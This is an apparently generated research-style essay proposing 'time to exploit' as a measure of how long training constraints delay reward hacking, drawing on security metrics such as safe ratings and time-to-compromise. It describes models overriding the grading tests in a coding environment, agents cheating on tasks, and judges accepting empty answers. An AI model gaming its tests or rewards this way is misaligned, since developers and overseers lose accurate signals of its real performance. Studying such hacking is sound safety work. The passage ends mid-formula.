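# Time to Exploit as a Measure of How Well Training Constraints Resist Reward Hacking

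## Background: reward hacking and the constraints used against it

Reward hacking occurs when a model in training gets a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. For example, a coding model may tamper with the tests that grade it, or a chatbot may pad its answers because longer answers score higher. Developers add constraints to training to limit this behaviour, and the best known is a penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model. They often judge a constraint by whether hacking appeared before the run ended. Time to exploit instead measures how much training passes before the model first gets reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is scored.

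### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers commonly train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a numerical reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes highly rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and they call each sampled attempt a rollout. Each training step samples a batch of rollouts, scores them and updates the parameters. In a small coding experiment, a step might use 256 rollouts (16 attempts at each of 16 problems), and a run might last a few hundred steps.

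Rewards come from several sources. Some developers ask people to compare pairs of responses, then train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. Others use a language model as the judge. For mathematics and programming, a program can check the final answer or run unit tests, and rewards of this kind are called verifiable rewards. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats all of these as lossy compressions of what the developer wants, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same score. Research on reward hacking therefore distinguishes the proxy reward, which is the score that training optimises, from the true reward, which is the quality that the score stands for and is not itself used to update the model.

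How the update uses the reward depends on the algorithm. Much of the evidence on the timing of reward hacking comes from GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method that Shao and colleagues published in 2024. GRPO samples a group of rollouts on the same task and scores each one against the others. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, write the score of a rollout with reward $q$ essentially as

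$$a = \frac{q - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. The update raises the probability of rollouts with positive scores and lowers that of rollouts with negative ones. Each score applies to the rollout as a whole, since GRPO has no separate network to work out which part of a response earned the reward.

If 15 of 16 attempts at a hard problem earn 0.5 and one earns 3.5, the mean is about 0.69 and the standard deviation about 0.73, so the one success scores +3.9 and each failure −0.26. If eight attempts succeed instead, each success scores only +1. If all 16 earn the same reward, every score is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Training therefore strongly reinforces a lone success on a hard problem, regardless of how that attempt earned its reward.

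### A model that replaces its own tests

A coding environment with a loophole illustrates reward hacking. The tasks are 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and the policy is Qwen3-4B, a small model with freely downloadable weights. In the version that Deng and colleagues use, the prompt names run_tests() as the function that will grade the answer but omits its code. If the model defines a function with that name in its answer, the environment runs the model's version. A response earns 0.5 for code that compiles and another 3 for passing either the real tests or the model's own. Code that compiles but doesn't solve the problem therefore earns the full 3.5 if it includes a test function that checks nothing.

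The loophole is the flaw in the environment, and an exploit is a response that earns reward through it. An exploit receives a proxy reward of 3.5, while a grader that ran only the real tests would have given it 0.5.

Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. At that rate, with 256 rollouts per step, an attempt appears about once every four steps. In 200-step runs with no countermeasure, the model learned to exploit the loophole after roughly 80 to 100 steps. By the end, it hacked on about 79% of problems it had not trained on, and on another 14% it gave a correct answer but also overrode the tests. A control model trained on the same problems with the loophole closed almost never hacked. This suggests that rewarding exploits during training caused the hacking, and it rules out a simple misreading of the prompt.

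Those correct answers with replaced tests are hard to classify under any definition of reward hacking. Deng and colleagues count them as hacks when the model's tests are weaker than the real ones, because they consider the intent visible. Skalse and colleagues, whose formal definition Wang and colleagues cite, reserve the term for cases where optimising the proxy lowers the true reward. Some of the Qwen runs met this stricter definition, because late in training the model shifted from correct answers with replaced tests to plain hacks and was unlearning how to solve the problems.

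Frontier models cheat too, not just small models in deliberately leaky environments. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of safety tests that includes the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. As of December 2026, this share was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, both from the previous month. These rates describe finished models, so they don't show when in training the habit formed or what the developers had done to prevent it.

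### The KL penalty

The most familiar constraint keeps the policy close to a reference policy, a fixed earlier model, usually the one from which the training started. To do so it needs a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities lie, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

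where the sum runs over all possible responses $y$ to a given prompt.

Take a task with only two possible responses, an honest attempt and one that overwrites the tests, and let the reference policy choose the exploit 1% of the time. A policy that also chooses it 1% of the time has a divergence of zero. At 2% the divergence is about 0.004, which is next to nothing. A policy that exploits half the time has a divergence of

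$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 1.96 - 0.34 = 1.61,$$

and one that always exploits reaches $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$. The order of the two policies matters: swapping them in the half-and-half case gives 0.64 instead of 1.61. In the order that training normally uses, the measure falls hardest on a policy that puts probability where the reference policy put very little.

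Real responses run to hundreds of words, so there are too many possible ones to sum over. *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on training language models describes the practical substitute, which is to sample responses from the policy, compute the log-probability of each under both models, and average the differences.

The penalised objective subtracts this divergence from the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

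Here $r(x,y)$ is the proxy reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the expectation is over prompts and the policy's own responses, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes drift from the reference policy. In the two-response example, suppose that the honest attempt fails and earns 0.5 while the exploit earns 3.5. Going from 1% exploits to 50% raises the expected reward by 1.47. The penalty for this change is 0.16 when $\beta = 0.1$, which leaves a net gain, but 1.61 when $\beta = 1$, which exceeds the added reward. The penalty does not distinguish hacking from other changes, so learning an honest skill that the reference policy rarely showed is penalized as much as learning an equally rare exploit.

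That drawback is one reason the penalty is now used less. The first work to train language models on human preferences, in 2019, set a target divergence and continually adjusted $\beta$ to stay near it. Later work settled on a small fixed $\beta$, and Lambert lists several 2026 training recipes that drop the term, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. In a recipe for terminal agents that he worked on, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team ended with $\beta = 0$. Newer recipes tend to limit how far the policy drifts from the model that generated the current rollouts, to address numerical instability in long agent tasks.

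Lambert also argues that verifiable rewards are much less prone to this kind of failure than reward models, so the penalty is less necessary. That is plausible if the checker has no loopholes. But the Qwen runs also used a verifiable reward, and with one loophole in it, the policy went from almost never hacking to hacking almost all the time in 200 steps.

### Conservative objectives

A second family of constraints, conservative objectives, discounts or avoids outputs for which the reward estimate has little data behind it. A reward model learns from a finite set of examples, and its estimates are more trustworthy on responses that resemble those examples. According to Wang and colleagues, a high proxy reward tends to go with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation then drives the policy towards outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where the score stops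 tracking quality. A simple conservative objective trains several reward models and uses the lowest of their scores. If three models rate a response 8, 7 and 3, the policy receives 3 rather than the average of 6, so it gains less from responses on which the models disagree. This differs from a KL penalty, which penalises distance from the reference policy rather than uncertainty about the reward, and a response can be high on one measure and low on the other.

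### From whether to when

Researchers can test either kind of constraint by training with it and looking for hacking. If hacking appears, the constraint failed, but a clean run of 200 steps shows only that hacking did not take hold in those 200 steps. The unprotected Qwen runs, for example, still looked clean at step 60, and hacking took hold later.

The yes-or-no test also misses differences between constraints. If hacking takes hold at step 300 under one constraint and at step 3,000 under another, both constraints pass in a 200-step run and fail in a 5,000-step run. A developer who plans to train for 1,000 steps would be better off with the second constraint but couldn't tell that from either result.

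The same starting model can begin to hack at very different times even when the reward is unchanged. Deng and colleagues collected 325 runs under 33 training recipes and found that the timing depended on the learning rate, the number of rollouts per problem and the order of the problems. Four orderings that they selected with a simulator delayed widespread hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four more ordinary ones, so training went on for nearly twice as long before it set in. Repeated runs of a single recipe also differed, so one run is a poor guide to how long that recipe delays hacking.

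Closing every loophole in advance gets harder as training environments grow more complex, and penalising the hacks that a monitor catches can teach a model to hide them. If some loopholes survive into training, a developer needs to know how long a constraint will keep a model from exploiting them.

The proposal is to measure time to exploit directly by training with and without the constraint, or with two rival constraints, and comparing how much training passes before the first exploit. Computer security researchers have already tried to rate systems by the time or effort an attacker needs to break in.

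"Time to exploit" is not a standard term in research on reward hacking. Published work mostly uses "onset", and definitions vary. Deng and colleagues define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as the point at which a gap between the proxy reward and a clean reward appears together with visible shortcut behaviour, and reports that it comes early for exploits of tone and wording and later for self-praise. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) defines it as the first recorded step in a single working session at which the agent switches from solving the task to exploiting the evaluation. In that study, 17 models each attempted 38 research tasks, and every model cheated on at least three without being told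 to. This version of onset is measured while an already trained model works, so it differs from time to exploit, which is measured over the course of training.

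## Time and effort as measures of security

### Safes rated in minutes

A burglar with enough time and the right tools can open any safe, so manufacturers sell burglary-resistant safes by how long they resist attack. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005), an American standard better known as UL 687, defines the classes, which include TL-15 and TL-30. TL stands for "tool", and the number is the time in minutes.

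The clock in these tests runs only while a tool is touching the safe, according to Safe and Vault Store, a retailer. It stops whenever the testers pause or change tools, so breaking into a TL-15 safe in a real burglary would take much longer than 15 minutes. According to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*, testers attack a TL-15 safe with common mechanical and electrical hand tools, and they succeed if they open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through it. The TL-30 test is nearly the same but gives two testers 30 minutes, according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*.

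A rating therefore specifies an attacker as well as a time. A TL-15 safe has held out against skilled testers who attacked its door and front face with hand tools. The rating doesn't measure how long the safe would resist a burglar who uses a cutting torch or goes in through the back. Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* likewise treats the attacker's skill, equipment and motivation as important when designing physical defences.

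### Effort in place of time

In the 1980s the US Department of Defense graded computer systems by the safeguards in their design, under criteria known as the Orange Book. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, objected that such a grade doesn't measure how well a system resists attack, and that a system with a higher grade might still be easier to break into. They proposed adapting a measure from reliability engineering, the probability that a machine will run for a stated time without failing, by counting a security breach as the failure.

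Time itself was harder to carry over. A computer that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, and those years are no evidence of security. An attacker may also prepare on a different machine, or bribe an employee in an instant. Littlewood and colleagues therefore replaced time with the effort that the attacker spends, which was meant to cover money, hours, skill and experience. If $E$ is the effort needed for the next breach, the security function is

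$$R(e) = P(E > e),$$

the probability that the system survives an attack of effort $e$. The security hazard rate is

$$h(e) = \frac{f(e)}{R(e)},$$

where $f$ is the probability density of $E$. Roughly, $h(e)$ is the chance of a breach in the next small unit of effort, given that none has happened yet.

In the simplest case the hazard is a constant $\lambda$. Then $R(e) = e^{-\lambda e}$, the mean effort to breach is $1/\lambda$, and an attacker who has failed for a week is no closer to success than one who has just started. Software failures often roughly follow this pattern, but Littlewood and colleagues gave two reasons why attacks might not.

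Attackers try their most promising ideas first, which makes the hazard fall. An attacker with three ideas might have a 20% chance of success with the first, 10% with the second if the first fails, and 5% with the third if both fail. Attackers also learn from failure, which makes the hazard rise. Someone guessing at random among 1,000 possible passwords, without repeats, has a 0.1% chance on the first guess, but a 1% chance on the next guess after 900 failures. The two tendencies might cancel out and leave the hazard roughly constant, but Littlewood and colleagues left that question to experiment.

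They also asked whether unlimited effort must always succeed. In the example with three ideas it doesn't, because an attacker who has run out of ideas never gets in, and $R(e)$ stays at 0.684 however much more effort follows. The mean effort to breach is then infinite, even though nearly a third of attacks succeed early, so describing the system takes the whole curve. The same would be true of a training constraint that prevented hacking in some runs and only delayed it in others.

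Effort is also hard to add up across several attackers. If they are independent and each faces the same constant hazard, only their total effort matters, so a hundred people who spend an hour each are as dangerous as one person who spends a hundred hours. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that the two are equivalent. Attackers may draw on the same short list of ideas, so that the hundredth person mostly repeats what the others have tried. A single persistent attacker, by contrast, can build on what she has learned.

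### Experiments with student attackers

Littlewood and Brocklehurst then tried out the idea on a real system with two researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes their pilot experiment, in which they let students attack 22 Sun workstations that shared one file server and that other people were using for ordinary work. The researchers planned for 10 to 15 attackers, all final-year computer engineering students who also worked with computers in their spare time. Each had a normal user account and physical access to the workstations but not the server. The researchers planted no flaws. They logged activity on the system and asked the students to report what they did and why.

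The design shows how hard it is to measure effort. Olovsson and colleagues wanted one number that combined time, money, education, skill and experience, but they had no obvious way to include expertise, so they chose students of similar ability instead. That is sensible, but it makes the measure something like a safe rating again, in hours of work by one kind of attacker.

Based on this and later experiments, Jonsson and Olovsson proposed that an attack has three phases in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997). In the first, attackers learn about the system and rarely break in. In the second, they use standard attacks, which succeed much more often. In the third, they have run out of standard attacks and have to invent new ones, and successes become rare again. A companion paper, *Security intrusion process* (1997), attributes any breach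 in the learning phase mostly to luck.

On this account, the hazard rises and then falls, so it fits neither of the simple patterns that Littlewood and colleagues described. But within the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, as a constant hazard would produce. Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that ordinary reliability methods might work for security.

That conclusion is weaker for the time to the first breach. The exponential pattern describes the times between breaches by people who already know the system, but the time to the first breach also includes the learning phase, when the hazard is lower. A constant rate estimated from the middle of an attack would therefore overestimate the chance of an early first breach.

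### Estimating the time to compromise

Few organisations can invite students to attack every system they own. In the 1990s Dacier, Deswarte, Ortalo and Kaâniche developed a way to calculate resistance from a list of known flaws, which they called the mean effort to security failure. They drew a graph in which each node is a set of privileges, such as those of an ordinary user or an administrator, and each arrow is a flaw that lets an attacker move from one set to another. Each arrow from node $i$ to node $j$ has a success rate $\lambda_{ij}$ per unit of effort. If the next move depends only on the attacker's current privileges, the graph is a Markov chain, and the mean effort $M_i$ to reach the target from node $i$ is

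$$M_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j \lambda_{ij}} + \sum_j \frac{\lambda_{ij}}{\sum_k \lambda_{ik}}\, M_j,$$

with $M = 0$ at the target. The first term is the mean effort before any move succeeds, and the second averages over where that move leads.

Suppose an attacker with an ordinary account can take over the administrator's account directly at a rate of 0.1 per hour, or a colleague's account at a rate of 0.4 per hour. From the colleague's account, the attacker can take over the administrator's at a rate of 0.2 per hour. The first takeover happens after two hours on average. In 80% of cases it is of the colleague's account, and the attacker then needs another five hours on average, so the mean effort to reach the administrator's account is 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 hours. Fixing the flaw that allows the direct takeover raises the mean effort to 2.5 + 5 = 7.5 hours.

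In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005) thought these graphs would become too large to manage for a real system, and doubted that an intelligent attacker behaves like a Markov chain. Their model calculates the expected number of days an attacker needs to gain a given level of privilege on one component of a system. It assumes the attacker works at a steady rate, so days can stand in for effort.

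The model distinguishes three situations. The attacker may already have a working attack for one of the component's known flaws. If not, the attacker has to find or write an attack for a known flaw. If that fails too, or the component has no known flaws, the attacker must wait for someone to discover a new flaw or discover one personally. The expected time is the average over these situations, weighted by their probabilities:

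$$T = P\,t_{\text{ready}} + (1-P)(1-u)\,t_{\text{known}} + (1-P)\,u\,t_{\text{new}}.$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the attacker has a ready-made attack that works, and $u$ is the probability that the attacker can't use any of the known flaws. McQueen and colleagues calculate $P$ as

$$P = 1 - e^{-vm/k},$$

where $v$ is the number of known flaws on the component, $m$ is the number of ready-made attacks the attacker has, and $k$ is the total number of known flaws in a public database, 9,447 at the time. They set $m$ at 50 for a novice, because one website offered 50 attacks that were trivial to use, and at 450 for an expert, on the assumption that the number grows exponentially with skill.

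The times come from a mixture of data and judgement. A ready-made attack takes one day. This is partly based on Jonsson's experiments, in which teams of two students needed about four hours per breach, and McQueen and colleagues call their choice somewhat arbitrary. Each attempt to find or write an attack for a known flaw takes 5.8 days, the average gap in 2004 between the announcement of a flaw and the appearance of code to attack it. An expert can use every known flaw, so one attempt is enough. A novice can use only 15% of them, a share that rests on one specialist's assessment of 20 flaws. If $s$ is the share an attacker can use, then $u = (1-s)^v$, and waiting for a new flaw takes

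$$t_{\text{new}} = \left(\frac{1}{s} - 0.5\right) \times 30.42 + 5.8$$

days, where 30.42 is the average number of days between discoveries of new flaws.

They applied the model to a small industrial control system before and after a security upgrade. The most exposed component had 19 serious known flaws before the upgrade. For an expert, $P$ is then about 0.60 and $u$ is zero, so

$$T \approx 0.60 \times 1 + 0.40 \times 5.8 \approx 2.9 \text{ days}.$$

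The upgrade left 11 flaws, and the expected time rose to 3.8 days. With no known flaws, the expected time would be 21 days for an expert and 193 for a novice. Some of the novice results don't follow from the model. With 19 flaws, its formula gives about 34 days, but the published figure is 55.5.

The case shows why the time needed to break in can be a more useful measure of security than the number of flaws. A scan of the whole system found 154 serious flaws before the upgrade and 21 afterwards, a fall of 86%. The most exposed component lost only 42% of its flaws, and the time an expert needed to break into it rose by about 30%. An expert needs only one usable flaw, so fixing flaws doesn't help much until nearly all are gone. A training environment may work the same way. If a model can earn full reward through any of ten loopholes, closing eight may barely delay hacking, especially if the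 remaining two are the easiest to find.

Leversage and Byres (2008), in *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise*, extended the approach from single components to whole systems. They divide a system into zones and model the attacker's path through them as a Markov chain, adapting models that biologists use to predict how predators behave. The method gives an interval for the mean time to compromise by an attacker of a stated skill level. They took the idea from physical security and meant the figure mainly for comparisons, so that a manager could see which improvement adds the most delay for its cost.

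These calculations need checking against real intrusions. *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (Holm, 2014) analysed intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. The exponential distribution fitted poorly. A Pareto distribution, which has a long tail, fitted the time to a computer's first intrusion better. Later intrusions on the same computer tended to come faster.

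Under a Pareto distribution the hazard falls over time, so computers that have gone a long while without an intrusion are less likely to suffer one soon. If some computers are easier targets than others, the hazard for the whole group would fall even if each computer's own hazard were constant, because the easy targets are broken into early and those still untouched are mostly hard ones. A researcher who pools training runs that use different recipes could likewise see a falling hazard and wrongly conclude that each run grows more resistant to reward hacking.

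### From disclosure to first attack

In computer security, "time to exploit" usually means the time between the disclosure of a software flaw, or the release of a patch for it, and the first attack that uses the flaw. The clock starts when information becomes public, not when someone starts to attack a particular system, so it measures how quickly attackers around the world react and how long owners have to install a fix. Time to exploit in training is closer to time to compromise, which measures how well one system resists attack.

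The two still affect each other. The 5.8 days in McQueen and colleagues' model is a gap of this kind, although it ends when attack code appears, not when an attack occurs. If attackers write code faster, the estimated time to compromise falls for every system with known flaws, even if its owner changes nothing. For an expert facing 19 flaws, cutting the 5.8 days to one day would reduce the estimate from 2.9 days to one.

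Attackers did get faster. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, put the average time from patch to exploitation at 63 days for 2018 and 2019, 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and five days for 2023. A company that took a month to install patches would have finished before the average attack in 2018 and 2019, but more than three weeks after it in 2023. A time measured with one generation of attackers can therefore greatly overstate how long the next will need. The same problem arises when a developer tests a training constraint on a small model and then relies on the result for a larger one that finds loopholes more easily.

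### How far to trust the numbers

The most serious objection to this line of work is that hardly anyone has tested its methods. *Quantified Security Is a Weak Hypothesis* (Verendel, 2009) surveyed methods published between 1981 and 2008 and found that it was unclear whether most of them were valid. Many borrowed assumptions from reliability theory or economics without evidence that these hold for security, and few researchers had compared their results with data from real systems. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu, 2016) still counted the measurement of security among the field's most important open problems.

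McQueen and colleagues had conceded much of this. They wrote that nobody had validated their estimates, that they had guessed the number of attacks available at each skill level, and that they had wrongly assumed attacks were spread evenly over flaws. A later revision of their model, *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation*, points to mathematical and methodological shortcomings in the original.

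The control system shows the limits of the defence that a manager only needs to compare two systems, so errors that affect both may cancel out. McQueen and colleagues consider a rival view in which a determined attacker can exploit any remaining flaw, and on that view the upgrade achieved nothing for the most exposed component. Counting flaws on that component suggests an improvement of 42%, and their own model suggests about 30% for an expert. None of the three results implies that the upgrade did harm, but they differ widely on whether it was worth the money, and only real attacks could show which is right.

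The comparison also depends on the guesses. If an expert has 225 ready-made attacks instead of 450, the expected times become 4.1 days before the upgrade and 4.7 after it, and the improvement shrinks from about 30% to 16%. Iannacone and Bridges (2019), in *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, recommend this kind of check, varying each input to see how much the result changes, and found that few earlier studies had done it. The check shows which guesses most need replacing with data, though it can't validate a model.

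Measuring an attacker's effort has worked better for passwords. Researchers can run a cracking program against a password and count the guesses it needs, and anyone can repeat the measurement. Pendleton and colleagues consider password measures among the better understood in the field, but caution that different programs guess in different orders and can give very different results for the same password. They suggest using several programs when the defender doesn't know which one an attacker will choose.

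### What carries over to training

Training is closer to password cracking than to burglary. An optimisation algorithm finds the loophole, its effort is measured in rollouts or steps, and the developer decides how many to run. Littlewood and colleagues had to leave aside how quickly attackers use effort in practice because that is hard to find out, but in training the developer can read it from the logs.

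A safe rating combines the time a safe resists attack with the tools used against it, and this form carries over well to training constraints. A claim that a constraint held for 200 steps means little unless it comes with the model, the environment, the learning rate, the number of rollouts per step and the event that counted as a failure. Deng and colleagues found that changing the training recipe alone moved the start of widespread hacking, so a step count is hard to interpret without the recipe.

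Developers can also repeat the experiment in a way that Jonsson and Olovsson could not. A student who has broken into a system can't attack it again as a beginner, so each student supplies only one time to first breach. A developer can reload the same starting model, change the random seed and train again, as often as the budget allows. With enough runs, the developer can estimate the curve $R(e)$ directly, without assuming a constant hazard, as long as the estimate accounts for runs that end before any hacking begins. This answers much of Verendel's objection for the setup tested, but not for a larger model or a different environment.

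The comparison also fails in other ways. A burglar wants to get in, plans accordingly and gives up on a method that has failed. An optimisation algorithm has no such aim and only samples responses and reinforces the ones that scored well, although a rollout may itself contain a plan to beat the tests. Training therefore finds a loophole only as often as the current policy happens to try it, which gives less reason to expect the best attacks to come first. The hazard may even rise for reasons unrelated to the loophole, for instance if practice at writing longer programs also makes the model more likely to write its own test function.

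A training constraint also acts on the attacker, whereas a thicker safe door leaves the burglar's abilities unchanged. A KL penalty affects everything the policy learns, so it can delay hacking simply by slowing all learning. Time to exploit should therefore be read alongside how much useful learning took place before the exploit, a check that safe ratings don't require.

Littlewood and colleagues noted that one breach can also make others easy, because some flaws let an attacker return with little effort. In training this happens automatically, since each rewarded exploit makes similar responses more likely. But a single update may change little, so hacking can become common long after the first success. Unlike a safe, which is breached at one moment, the unprotected Qwen runs had isolated attempts early on and frequent hacking only much later.

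## Defining the first exploit and choosing the unit of time

Researchers have to choose what counts as the "first exploit" because a training run has no single moment of breach. It could be the first rewarded exploit the policy samples, the first lasting rise in how often it exploits, or the point at which exploits dominate its output. These can occur far apart in the same run.

### Which event counts

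If attempts are independent and as frequent as they were in Qwen3-4B before training, 90% of runs will contain an attempted hack by step ten. Some attempts fail, so the first rewarded exploit comes a little later, but probably still long before hacking becomes common. The timing of such an early event depends little on the constraint. For example, a KL penalty is zero at the first step, because the policy hasn't yet moved away from the reference policy, and ten steps later the policy has moved only slightly. The first sampled exploit therefore mostly measures how often the starting model tries the loophole.

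A policy may also sample a few exploits without learning to exploit regularly. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with an AI judge as the only source of reward. Some of their judges accept empty answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". In one control run, the policy produced five such responses in 76,800 samples, and exploitation never became regular.

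Recording a single exploit works better when one exploit quickly leads to the next. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had already trained models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games, and recorded the game in which each model first opened a hidden file containing the answer. A model that had done this once almost always did it again. But during training, one rewarded exploit among 256 rollouts may barely change the policy, so researchers usually record when exploits reach some rate instead.

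Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B in a coding environment with the same kind of loophole that Deng and colleagues used, but they define the rate by comparing exploits with correct answers instead of setting a fixed share.

| Study | Event | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues | First game in which the model uses a planted hack | Ten games in a row, with no training |
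| Lyu and colleagues | Exploits at least 5 percentage points above their starting share at two evaluations in a row | 200 answers to evaluation problems, every 10 steps |
| *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | The gap between proxy and clean reward and the share of high-scoring responses with a shortcut both reach a threshold | Training rollouts, averaged over five steps |
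| Wong and colleagues | More exploits than correct answers, or a correct share below half the starting model's | Training rollouts |
| Deng and colleagues | At least half of rollouts are exploits | Training rollouts in one step |

Lyu and colleagues' rule detects an early rise in exploits. If one of the 200 answers is an exploit at the start, 11 must be exploits at two evaluations in a row. Subtracting the starting share keeps the judge's ordinary mistakes from counting as hacking. The count still depends on the threshold, and requiring a rise of 2.5 points at a single evaluation would have given 12 events instead of nine in the same 24 runs.

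Deng and colleagues' rule marks a much later point, after the policy has been learning from exploits for some time. Under that rule, a run would never reach onset if the constraint let exploits climb to 40% of rollouts and held them there.

Under Wong and colleagues' rule, the threshold for hacking depends on how hard the problems are. Their model initially answered 20% of a hard problem set correctly and 49% of an easy one. At those rates, a 30% share of exploits would count as hacking on the hard set but not on the easy one. They found that hacking began about 70 steps later on the easy set, and the definition may account for some of that delay. A run can also count as hacking if its share of correct answers falls sharply, even if it never uses the loophole.

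Any exploit rate depends on which rollouts count as exploits. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, call a program a hack if it passes at least 80% of the tests used for reward but less than 10% of the complete tests. A program that passes 15% of the complete tests counts as narrow but honest. Deng and colleagues use a stricter rule in a second environment, where the model can hard-code the answers to example tests shown in the prompt. A hack must pass every example test and fail every other test. A hard-coded program that returns 0 for every other input would not count if the answer to any hidden test were 0. Strict rules like these make false positives less likely, but they also make the measured onset later.

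### An interval instead of a single step

Researchers can handle an arbitrary threshold by using several. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduced CHERRL, an environment where one AI judge scores responses against a list of criteria and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 for a chosen shortcut, such as self-praise. The first judge's score is the clean reward, so the researchers can calculate how much of the proxy reward comes from the shortcut. They also calculate the share of top-scoring responses that contain the shortcut.

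They combined three thresholds for the average gap between the two rewards (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four thresholds for the share of responses (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). Each of the 12 pairs gives a candidate onset, the first step at which both measures reach their thresholds. The most common candidate becomes the reference onset, and the earliest and latest form an interval around it. Since a higher threshold can't produce an earlier onset, the loosest pair sets the start of the interval and the strictest pair sets the end.

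In one run, the model answered health questions and received a bonus for self-praise. The first exploit came between steps 460 and 466 under all 12 definitions. In another run, the task was to follow instructions and the bonus rewarded a three-part format. There, the first exploit came as early as step 301 or as late as step 443, depending on the definition, because the format spread gradually from an occasional structure to a fixed template. A claimed delay of 100 steps would be much larger than the first range but smaller than the second.

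Using the same thresholds with and without a constraint removes only part of this problem, because a constraint can slow the rise in exploits instead of delaying its start. Suppose exploits reach 15% of responses at step 300 and 30% at step 320 without the constraint. With it, they reach 15% at step 300 and 30% at step 440. The constraint then delays onset by zero or 120 steps, depending on the threshold. Reporting when each run reaches both thresholds would show that the constraint slowed the rise.

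The interval shows how much the answer for one run depends on the definition. It is not a confidence interval, and a second run with a different random seed could fall outside it.

### Steps, rollouts and other clocks

Most studies count training steps, which are easy to read from the logs, but the amount of training in a step varies. In Deng and colleagues' main recipes, each step covers 16 problems with 16 to 64 rollouts per problem, or 256 to 1,024 rollouts in total. If hacking begins at step 40 with the largest batches and at step 100 with the smallest, the first run has used 40,960 rollouts and the second 25,600. The first run therefore began hacking after fewer steps but more rollouts. Rollouts are the better unit for measuring how many chances the policy had to find the loophole, and steps are better for measuring how many updates it received.

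Rewarded exploits are a third possible unit. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the policy collected 234 to 804 rewarded exploits of a given kind before that kind took hold. Counting them helps show how a constraint works. If a constraint makes the policy try the loophole half as often, the number of steps to onset may roughly double while the number of rewarded exploits stays the same. If it weakens the effect of each reward, the policy will need more rewarded exploits to reach the same exploit rate. However, someone has to check every rollout for exploits, not just a sample.

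Compute, usually measured in GPU-hours, is the most useful unit for a budget. It includes what the constraint itself uses, such as the compute for running a reference policy or several reward models. GPU-hour figures don't carry over well between models. In Deng and colleagues' main environment, a step took about 0.25 GPU-hours for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.06 for the 0.6-billion one. Hacking can also change how long a run takes. Lyu and colleagues' runs took an average of 2.7 hours when an exploit took over and shortened the responses, and between 5.5 and 7 hours otherwise.

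Time to exploit can also be measured as the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy when hacking begins. If hacking begins at a divergence of 1.5 both with and without a KL penalty, the penalty has slowed the policy's movement but hasn't changed how far it can move before it hacks. But KL divergence doesn't distinguish hacking from other changes, so two runs at the same divergence may have learned quite different things.

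To show what the developer got out of the training, time to exploit should be measured as the gain in true performance before onset, which none of these units captures. Suppose a model starts with 20% correct answers and gains 0.1 percentage points per step, and hacking begins at step 100, when the model has reached 30%. A constraint delays onset to step 200 but halves the speed of learning to 0.05 points per step, so the model has again reached 30% when hacking begins. Measured in steps, the constraint looks twice as good as having none, but the model performs no better at onset and training it to that point costs about twice as much. A developer who could spot the onset and stop would do better without the constraint.

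More generally, if true performance rises by $v$ per step until onset at step $T$, the gain at onset is $vT$. A constraint increases this gain only if

$$\frac{T_{\text{with}}}{T_{\text{without}}} > \frac{v_{\text{without}}}{v_{\text{with}}},$$

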